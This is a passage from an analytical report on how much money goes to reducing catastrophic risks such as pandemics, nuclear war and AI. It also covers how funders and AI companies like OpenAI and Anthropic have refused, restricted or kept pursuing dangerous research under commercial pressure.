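Spending on pandemic prevention is much harder to add up, because the same laboratories, vaccine factories and hospitals also deal with ordinary disease. The best-documented part is research on vaccines, drugs and tests. IPPS, an international secretariat, tracks progress towards having all three ready within 100 days of a new threat. Its *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026) describes this research as "reactive and reliant on US funding", and finds that funding has fallen for most pathogens and most types of product. Closures of major American programmes have disrupted work on vaccines, drugs and tests, which IPPS takes as a sign that the effort depends on few funders.

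"Reactive" funding arrives after an outbreak, when voters and ministers are frightened, which is too late for research that takes years.

Some governments pay more steadily. The European Union has promised €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027 to CEPI, a partnership that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases. This keeps the EU's yearly contribution at about €37 million. Private donors concerned with existential risk also fund biosecurity, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the better known, gave it only about $2.6 million in 2025.

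### Nuclear war

Governments pay for arms control, inspections and the protection of nuclear material. Foundations pay for much of the independent research and debate, and until recently much of that money came from the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago. It gave $460 million for nuclear security over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. It then announced $30 million in closing grants and made the last of them in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

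In 2015, MacArthur set a goal of ending production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. It left because its board decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, not because it thought the danger had passed. It still saw significant evidence that the organisations it funded were having an effect. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* adds that such programmes were always meant to be temporary. MacArthur might have kept funding the work if it had set an easier goal, even with the same research and the same danger.

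Foundations' grants on nuclear issues fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, which credits the figures to a database of peace and security grants. Most of the fall came before MacArthur announced its exit in July 2021, so the exit can't be the whole cause. Yearly totals also swing when a foundation records a multi-year grant in a single year. But grant recipients told Inside Philanthropy that nuclear security had the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving, because it had so few other funders (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*).

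### AI safety

Most private money for AI safety outside the companies comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of its funds. No funder's accounts give a total for the whole field, so these figures are partly estimates from mid-2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Basis of the figures |
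|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | The 2025 figure adds up public grants from two of its funds |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | The forecast doubles the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess at the AI share of $1 billion for all causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million | About $29 million of the 2025 money was for AI |

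The $400 million probably doesn't include all of Coefficient's AI safety funding, because it leaves out unpublished grants. It may also include some work on other risks, since one of the two funds covers global catastrophic risks in general. The $1 billion forecast is about as much as Coefficient reportedly gave to all causes in 2025, so reaching it would require very fast growth.

With smaller funders included, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because Longview mainly advises other donors and some funders give to each other. Individually documented grants add up to far less, about $335 million from all funders, including governments, between the start of 2024 and mid-2026. The gap between the two methods is a good reason to treat both results as rough estimates.

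The label "safety" is also ambiguous. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of this was general support for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and now a leading developer of advanced AI. An analyst could count that grant as safety research, capability research or some of each.

### Whether money follows danger

The latest figures for the four risks measure different things:

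| Risk | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | $300 million in 2026 | NASA's new telescope, without the rest of its programme |
| Pandemics | €37 million a year in 2026–27 | One contribution, from the EU to CEPI |
| Nuclear war | $27 million in 2021 | Foundations' grants, without government spending |
| AI | About $550 million in 2025 | Donors' grants, without government or company spending |

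These figures allow a rough comparison of asteroids and AI, but not a ranking of all four risks. The last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction hit 66 million years ago, which suggests a chance of about 1.5 in a million per century of another such impact. In the surveys described earlier, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 5 per cent, about 33,000 times as high. Donors spend less than twice as much on AI safety as the asteroid telescope costs.

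The 5 per cent figure is an opinion and the asteroid figure comes from the geological record, so the true ratio could be very different. NASA's telescope is looking mainly for smaller objects, since astronomers have already found most of the asteroids wider than a kilometre. An asteroid 50 to 200 metres wide passed inside the Moon's orbit in 2020. If it had hit Earth, it could have flattened buildings more than 20 kilometres away. Much of the asteroid budget therefore protects people against regional disasters rather than global catastrophes.

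Funders do the most good by spending where the next dollar lowers risk the most, not by spending in proportion to each danger. If each American life is valued at $10 million, removing the whole century's risk of an extinction-sized impact would be worth about $5 billion to Americans. Lowering the risk from AI by one hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $340 billion to them. However, nobody can show that any AI safety programme has done this, whereas NASA can say what its telescope should find and by when.

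Still, funders don't seem to have set these budgets by how dangerous each risk is. Asteroid funding grew when it served plans for human spaceflight, pandemic funding rises and falls with outbreaks, and the largest nuclear-risk donor left because it no longer expected to reach its own target.

### What AI companies spend on safety

AI companies also pay for safety research, but they publish little about how much they spend. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Wang and Soni of Reuters. Anthropic categorised the work itself, on a best-effort basis. Its share prospectus doesn't disclose what it spends on safety research.

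The 6 per cent figure covers only computing power, for one week at one company. The share of staff working on safety could be higher, because some safety research needs many people and few chips. The figure also depends on how Anthropic labels work that makes a model both safer and more useful, and a company that advertises its safety has a reason to count such work as safety research. Gan's models of AI companies, described earlier, start from a slightly higher share, about 9 per cent of the computing power used for research.

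Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, and donors' AI safety grants are far below 1 per cent of that. This comparison, which campaigners often make, shows how small the field is next to the industry, but it is a poor measure of neglect. Most of the equipment will serve customers for years, while a grant mainly pays salaries for a year or two. Safety researchers inside the companies also use some of the same chips. The right amount of safety research depends on what it can achieve, not on how much companies spend on infrastructure. Comparing research budgets for safety and capability would be fairer, but the companies don't publish them.

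### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of the estimated $550 million for AI safety in 2025. Because the field depends so heavily on one donor, it could lose most of its funding for reasons unrelated to the research.

This happened on a smaller scale in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August, and perhaps $32 million in all. When FTX collapsed in November, the grants stopped at once, and some recipients had to return money they had already received. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had received $6.6 million from FTX that year and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy. AI had not become any safer by 2023, but Open Philanthropy gave Redwood only $5.3 million that year and so did not make up for the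 loss of FTX's money.

Having several funders helps less if their money comes from the same place. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how one AI safety group raised its money for 2025 from a "diverse group" that included Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI argues, reasonably, that a mixture of funders protects its independence, but this mixture is narrower than the five names suggest. Open Philanthropy paid $55 million to set up the Georgetown centre in 2019, and an association of AI companies supports the AI Safety Fund.

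Concentrated funding also gives a few people's opinions great weight. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86 per cent of its money to AI. Work on global catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, which would include nuclear war and asteroids, received about $160,000, less than 0.5 per cent. The fund used to support a wider mix, and several of its earlier recipients have since moved into AI. They may have moved because the funding did, or they and the fund may both have reacted to how fast AI was advancing.

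The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that few interest groups organise around dangers that seem decades away, so anyone willing to spend money on them has an outsized influence on policy and public debate. Drezner, who dislikes many of the ideas that technology billionaires have paid to promote, expects scholars to gravitate to these donors and avoid contradicting them. He wants other foundations to fund alternatives. He offers no measurements, but his prediction resembles what researchers found in fields that depended on one industry's money, such as the study of lead's effects on health.

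### Charitable money from AI shares

AI companies' own wealth could soon exceed everything donors have given so far. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes several plans:

- Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge is non-binding.
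- The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, that is $75 billion.
- When employees give shares to charity, the company matches the gift with shares of its own. Many of the 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

OpenAI's wealth also supports the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company. By mid-2026 the foundation had announced about $130 million in grants. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

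If Anthropic's founders gave 1 per cent of their pledge to AI safety, it would be $1.1 billion, twice the estimated total donors gave to the field in 2025. But they haven't said how much they will give to it. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share, and at least one co-founder plans to give to an American savings scheme for children. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Spending so much money well also takes staff, and the OpenAI Foundation had only about two people working on AI safety grants in mid-2026.

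Donors who hold AI shares have a conflict of interest when they fund safety research. Suppose a group they fund finds a fault that would force AI companies to delay their products, or persuades a government to limit how fast they develop new ones. If the news cut Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent, the founders' pledged shares would lose $11 billion and the Public Benefit Fund $7.5 billion. Even a donor who intends to give everything away may sincerely believe that $11 billion for charity would do more good than the delay. The group may also choose topics less likely to lower the share price, without anyone asking it to.

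Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic as well as the largest funders of AI safety. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That addresses the most obvious problem, private gain, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, its budget still depends on Anthropic's value. It could end that dependence by selling the shares and investing in something unrelated to AI. The couple haven't disclosed which nonprofit it is, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares or what it funds.

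One argument for keeping AI shares is that they should rise if AI advances faster than expected, giving donors more to spend on safety as the danger grows. But a serious accident or a strict law could make the shares fall. Funding for research would then shrink, as it did for the groups that depended on FTX, and this might happen when the research was needed most.

### Whether researchers gain by exaggerating risk

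People who study catastrophic risk have a conflict of interest too. The more dangerous a threat sounds, the more easily they can raise money to study it, and a researcher who concluded that the threat was negligible might have to find another job. The sums are far smaller than those at stake for AI companies, but they matter a lot to a small institute with one main funder. The promised wealth from AI will strengthen this incentive.

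Money may not be the strongest incentive for researchers to overstate the risk they study. Someone who has spent ten years on one danger has skills, friends and a reputation tied to it, and would find it hard to accept that another danger deserves more attention. If researchers could move easily between risks, they would gain less by overstating their own. Funders can distort the field in the same way, without wanting anyone to exaggerate, by giving to applicants who share their alarm.

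Some evidence counts against the idea that researchers worry about AI because they are paid to. The surveys that found a median estimate of 5 per cent covered people who publish in leading AI venues, and most AI researchers don't live on safety grants. Many are paid to make AI more capable, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. Their estimates could still be wrong, and AI safety specialists may give higher ones for good or bad reasons.

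Astronomers face the same temptation to exaggerate, but others can check their work. In January 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 passed 1 per cent, which required NASA to notify the government. New observations in February reduced the estimate to a negligible level, as NASA's Office of Inspector General recounts. A lasting scare might have helped the planetary defence budget, but observatories send their measurements to a shared public database, so nobody could have kept it going for long. Researchers who estimate the risk from AI or engineered pathogens have no comparable measurements, so their colleagues can dispute an exaggerated estimate but can't prove it wrong. The same is true when companies play the risk down.

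## Cases in which funders stopped or refused dangerous research

Funders who judge a line of research too dangerous can refuse to pay for it, often without waiting for a new law. The refusal stops the work only if nobody else pays. If each possible funder independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing a project, three funders would all refuse 73 per cent of the time, but 30 would all refuse only 4 per cent of the time. Real funders' decisions aren't independent, because they consult many of the same scientists. If those scientists agree that the work is too dangerous, funders will tend to refuse together.

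### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research studies genetic changes that give an organism a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes it as a broad field. The dispute is about the part that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. This halted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) let ten of them resume before the pause ended.

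In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A panel in the health department assessed projects likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen, but the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to send it to the panel. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and the government again funded some of the bird flu work that the pause had stopped.

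President Trump ordered a new halt in May 2025. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

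The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the earlier review rules. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven kinds of result. These include making a biological agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce such a result can receive funding if a new independent board finds it falls outside the ban. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place.

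Supporters of strict rules argue that one escaped pathogen could start a pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long made this argument, cautiously backed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson challenges his opponents to name a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from making a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters also object to letting agencies judge their own projects, and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that the new policy ends this practice.

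Wain-Hobson was answering W. Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, and Baruch Fischhoff, who had argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating possible pandemics. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objects to the policy's broad definitions and high penalties, and expects the policy to weaken the country's defences against disease. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers run experiments because they can't always predict the results.

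Neither side has measured how many lives the research saves or endangers. The complaint about vague wording is easier to judge, because people who want tighter control share it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch told *Science* the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that a broad refusal can also stop research that carries little pandemic risk and may protect people.

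### What the rules leave to private funders

The government can attach conditions to its own money, but according to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. A university with federal life science grants must look for dangerous work that other funders support and report it once a year. The policy strongly encourages the university to prevent such work but doesn't plainly forbid it. An institution without federal funds doesn't have to report, although ignoring the policy may count against it if it later applies for federal money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that a government working group would consider further rules for private funding. Separate federal laws on possessing certain pathogens apply regardless of who funds the research.

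The reporting rule has the most force over institutions that depend heavily on federal money. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life science grants. If it hides a $2 million private project, it risks being denied new grants for five years, which could mean losing up to $1 billion. A company with no federal grants faces no comparable loss.

Researchers with federal grants can avoid federal review by using other money for an experiment. In 2022, Boston University scientists published work on an altered coronavirus. NIH had not reviewed the experiments in advance. The university said it did not have to tell NIH because it had paid for them itself, although federal grants had helped to develop the scientists' methods. Under the 2026 policy, the university would at least have to assess such work and report it if it met the policy's definitions.

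Work can also move abroad. The policy bars federal funding for research in designated countries of concern, but their governments can pay for it themselves.

### Mirror life

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms, like left and right hands, and known organisms are built almost entirely from one set. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. They asked funders to commit not to fund mirror life research and scientists to pause it, according to AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association.

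Some of the researchers had previously worked towards mirror life themselves, which makes their warning more credible because they were giving up their own research goal. The danger is still a prediction. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language overview from kz24.news, reports that British scientific advisers cautioned that the mirrored structure might help bacteria escape immunity but might also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells.

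Several funders in the United States quickly confirmed that they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The American policy of July 2026 lists creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so such work can't receive federal money. Institutions in Paris, Manchester and Singapore have held conferences on the subject. It is less clear what large private funders in other countries will do. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether any major international private funder will adopt a specific policy on mirror life by the end of 2030.

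Funders gave up little by refusing. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, calls interest in these bacteria "currently academic" and says it can think of no beneficial use for them. It adds that making them would take large investments over a decade or more. No company was selling mirror organisms or had a large investment in them to protect.

The institute wants research on mirror molecules to continue. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. The institute says this research doesn't directly enable anyone to create mirror bacteria, and that chemists can already make the molecules needed for medicine without living mirror cells. But funders must still decide which of the research leading toward mirror cells to refuse. Slides from a National Academies meeting recommend withholding money from "key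 enabling technologies" as well as from mirror life itself. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says that no established mechanism exists for deciding which research to restrict. Public funders' refusal to support mirror cells would not stop drug companies from paying for a tool that happened to make mirror cells easier to create.

The warning's signatories believe that nobody is actively trying to create mirror bacteria. This doesn't yet prove that the refusals worked, because the technology was at least ten years away anyway. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report which warns that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. The report says that others might try if they reject the evidence of danger or hope for a weapon they could control. It recommends working with China on shared restraint.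 Some scientists think a legal ban would be premature.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet. One proposal is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere. This could disrupt monsoons, and if it stopped suddenly after many years, temperatures could rise quickly. Research can help opponents as well as supporters, since an experiment might show that the method is too dangerous to use.

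Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a very small amount of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The first phase had a budget of about $3 million in 2018, and private donors, including Bill Gates, supported Harvard's wider research programme. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, and environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the project could lead towards deployment. The project's own advisory committee recommended a delay, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. It had lost permission for the test flight, but its funders had not withdrawn.

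Other funders have since put much larger sums into the field. In May 2025 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £56.8 million, then about $75 million, to 21 projects, five of which included plans for small outdoor experiments. The money also covers computer models, monitoring and research on ethics. ARIA says it does not fund deployment and requires environmental assessments and local consultation before any outdoor work. Critics worry that public experiments will make deployment seem normal and reduce the pressure to cut emissions. Parliament exempted ARIA from Britain's freedom of information law, which makes its assurances harder to check.

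Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, had also raised about $75 million by late 2025, including $60 million in one round from private investors. It is developing its own particle and the equipment to spread it. It hopes to sell this system to governments and says it would deploy it only at a government's request.

Stardust's investors profit only if a government decides to use such a system. This gives the company a reason to play down side effects and argue for early deployment. Patents and trade secrets could make independent checks harder, and in late 2025 the company still hadn't revealed what its particle was made of. Once a government had started using the system, it would need new particles every year and might not be able to stop safely, so the supplier could charge a high price. David Keith, one of the scientists behind SCoPEx, has argued that for-profit development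 damages public trust in the research.

In the company's favour, private investors are paying for engineering that taxpayers may not want to finance, and those investors lose their money if no government buys. Refusing to buy could therefore be more effective than refusing to fund research. But many governments could afford deployment, which published estimates say would cost a few billion dollars a year, and Stardust needs only one large customer.

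### Comparing the three cases

| | Dangerous pathogen research | Mirror life | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible payers | Many: governments, universities, foundations and companies | Few so far | Several governments, donors and investors |
| Cost | Often that of an ordinary grant, if a secure laboratory already exists | Large investments over at least a decade | A few million dollars for a small experiment, billions a year for deployment |
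| Commercial value | Some, if it helps to make vaccines or drugs | None known for the organisms, some for mirror molecules | Possibly large, but only if governments buy |
| Agreement among scientists | Deep disagreement about risks and benefits | Wide agreement against creating the organisms, less on a legal ban | Disagreement about whether to experiment at all |

Scientific agreement seems to matter when funders refuse research, and scientists who disagree about gain-of-function research can agree about mirror life. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have defended gain-of-function research, applied their usual tests of risk and benefit to mirror organisms in 2026 and concluded that nobody should make them. Wain-Hobson argues in *More tedium to call out* that the same tests should have led them to reject the most dangerous pathogen research too. A funder who refuses to pay for mirror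 life will therefore face little pressure from scientists to reconsider, while one who refuses pathogen research will hear that the decision endangers public health.

High costs help funders stop dangerous research because a scientist can't easily pay for a ten-year programme from spare university funds. They help less once investors expect a large return, as Stardust's investors apparently do. This fits Bostrom's view that bans are unlikely to stop a technology with great commercial potential.

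We can't tell from three cases which of the four conditions matters most. Mirror life has the most favourable conditions on all four, so its apparent success could be due to any of them, or to the difficulty of the science. Some outcomes are also harder to see than others. A secret weapons programme could continue after a public funding ban, and a project that funders quietly turned down years ago would not be among the famous cases. Geoengineering research grew after SCoPEx was stopped, so stopping one project doesn't always stop the field, but these cases aren't enough to estimate how often refusal works.

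Researchers could get better evidence by following the 40 pathogen projects that NIH suspended in 2025 and recording whether each one ended, stayed on hold pending federal funding, or continued with private or foreign money. They could then check whether the cheapest and most commercially useful projects were the most likely to continue.

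## Cases of AI companies under commercial pressure

AI companies pay for their research with sales and investors' money, so no grant-maker can stop a dangerous project by refusing to fund it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised at the start to put humanity's interests before profit. They then needed far more money than donors were likely to give, so they raised it from investors who expect a return.

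### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders said they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors pledged $1 billion but, by OpenAI's later account, gave only about $130 million.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit board's control, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so the cap would limit returns only if the company was enormously successful.

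OpenAI's nonprofit directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Safety was reportedly one of their reasons, and former directors have since testified that Altman misled them. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated Altman, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left to start competing companies.

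Gioino's article describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who compare this episode with the history of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts followed and Unilever lost billions in market value. It then gave the partner permanent rights and later spun off its ice cream business. Fried concludes that in both cases those protecting the mission hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

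The OpenAI case shows a limit to legal control, since the directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the staff stay without him. Two cases are too few to establish that such guardians usually fail.

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. Fried doubts that these powers constrain the company much more than before, because Altman chose the current board and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, which Fried thinks matters less because state attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

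Fried says that nobody chose this structure as the best one available. OpenAI adapted it whenever it needed funds, within the limits of its original nonprofit form. If the 2025 terms lower the company's share price, he wouldn't be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change them. Investors affected OpenAI without having to choose research topics, because its need for their money changed who could stop the research.

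### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team.

Ten months later, both had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

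Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept the promise without knowing how much computing power it had in July 2023 and how much it has given to this work since. The wording also fixed the amount at 20 per cent of what OpenAI had then, so the promised share shrinks as the company's computing power grows. After tenfold growth, it would be 2 per cent of the total.

The reports of refused requests are more informative than the percentage because they suggest the team competed with other projects for chips and lost. They come from people on the losing side, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. But OpenAI could have answered the reports by publishing the figures.

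### Anthropic's promise to pause

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, though personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed, as several former employees told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor and the newsletter *Transformer* reported. The company now publishes risk reports and plans for its safety work instead. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

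Under the new condition, the promise no longer applies when keeping it would hurt the company most. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause for a few months and still be first, while a company in a close race might lose customers, staff and investors. In the race models described earlier, developers also cut safety most when the race is close. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would protect hardly anyone if less careful rivals carried on. That may be true, but if so, the earlier promise was worth little from the start and outsiders were wrong to rely on it.

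Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the company's tests had found Mythos could discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards against the most dangerous cyber, biological and chemical requests. The original Mythos is still available only to selected partners.

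The delay cost Anthropic sales, but it also protected the company from the scandal of criminals using its newest product to break into its customers' computers. Companies already have good commercial reasons to prevent such quick, traceable harm. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic held Mythos back when it "felt they were leading the pack". The case therefore fits the February policy and doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were close behind.

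Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of conviction. The company had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir since November 2024, but refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February 2026 and the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The refusal may have pleased employees and some customers, but it angered the Pentagon, a very powerful customer.

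### The prospectus and the share listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company. A private share sale raised another $26 billion.

Anthropic already had about $131 billion in cash at the end of June, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a reading of Anthropic's prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its cash and the proceeds of the listing together cover about a quarter of that.

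About $450 billion of the commitments are cloud computing agreements that run for seven to ten years, and Anthropic can't cancel most of them. Spread evenly, they would cost $45–64 billion a year. The company's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for a year and its revenue stopped growing, it would still owe the money. It could use the idle chips to serve customers or for safety research, but only serving customers would bring in revenue to help cover the payments.

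The company had described the same pressure in a September draft of the prospectus. Wang and Soni report that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. It also said that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. But it said it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI. Amodei had made that argument in 2025, when he told *Fortune* that businesses want models they can understand and control (summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). He may be right about reliability, but customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone.

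The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for all the harm it may cause. According to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic also said in the risk factors that competition could pull it away from its mission and damage its culture.

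These warnings are unusually frank, but they also protect the company, because shareholders who lose money can't easily claim they weren't warned. The warnings don't commit Anthropic to do anything about the risks. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

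In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public purpose. Any such discount was hard to see on the first day, when the shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price and the company ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Nobody can tell how much safety had to do with either the rise or the fall.

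### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so the balance depends on who the directors are.

The company has five classes of shares, as set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and explained by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

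| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

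The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz comments that this looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can choose directors who might.

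Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of its board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston, who had been following the company's promise to do this, said it had "Kinda" kept it. For one of its four seats on the seven-member board, the trust nominates a director but can't appoint or remove one without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control (HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*).

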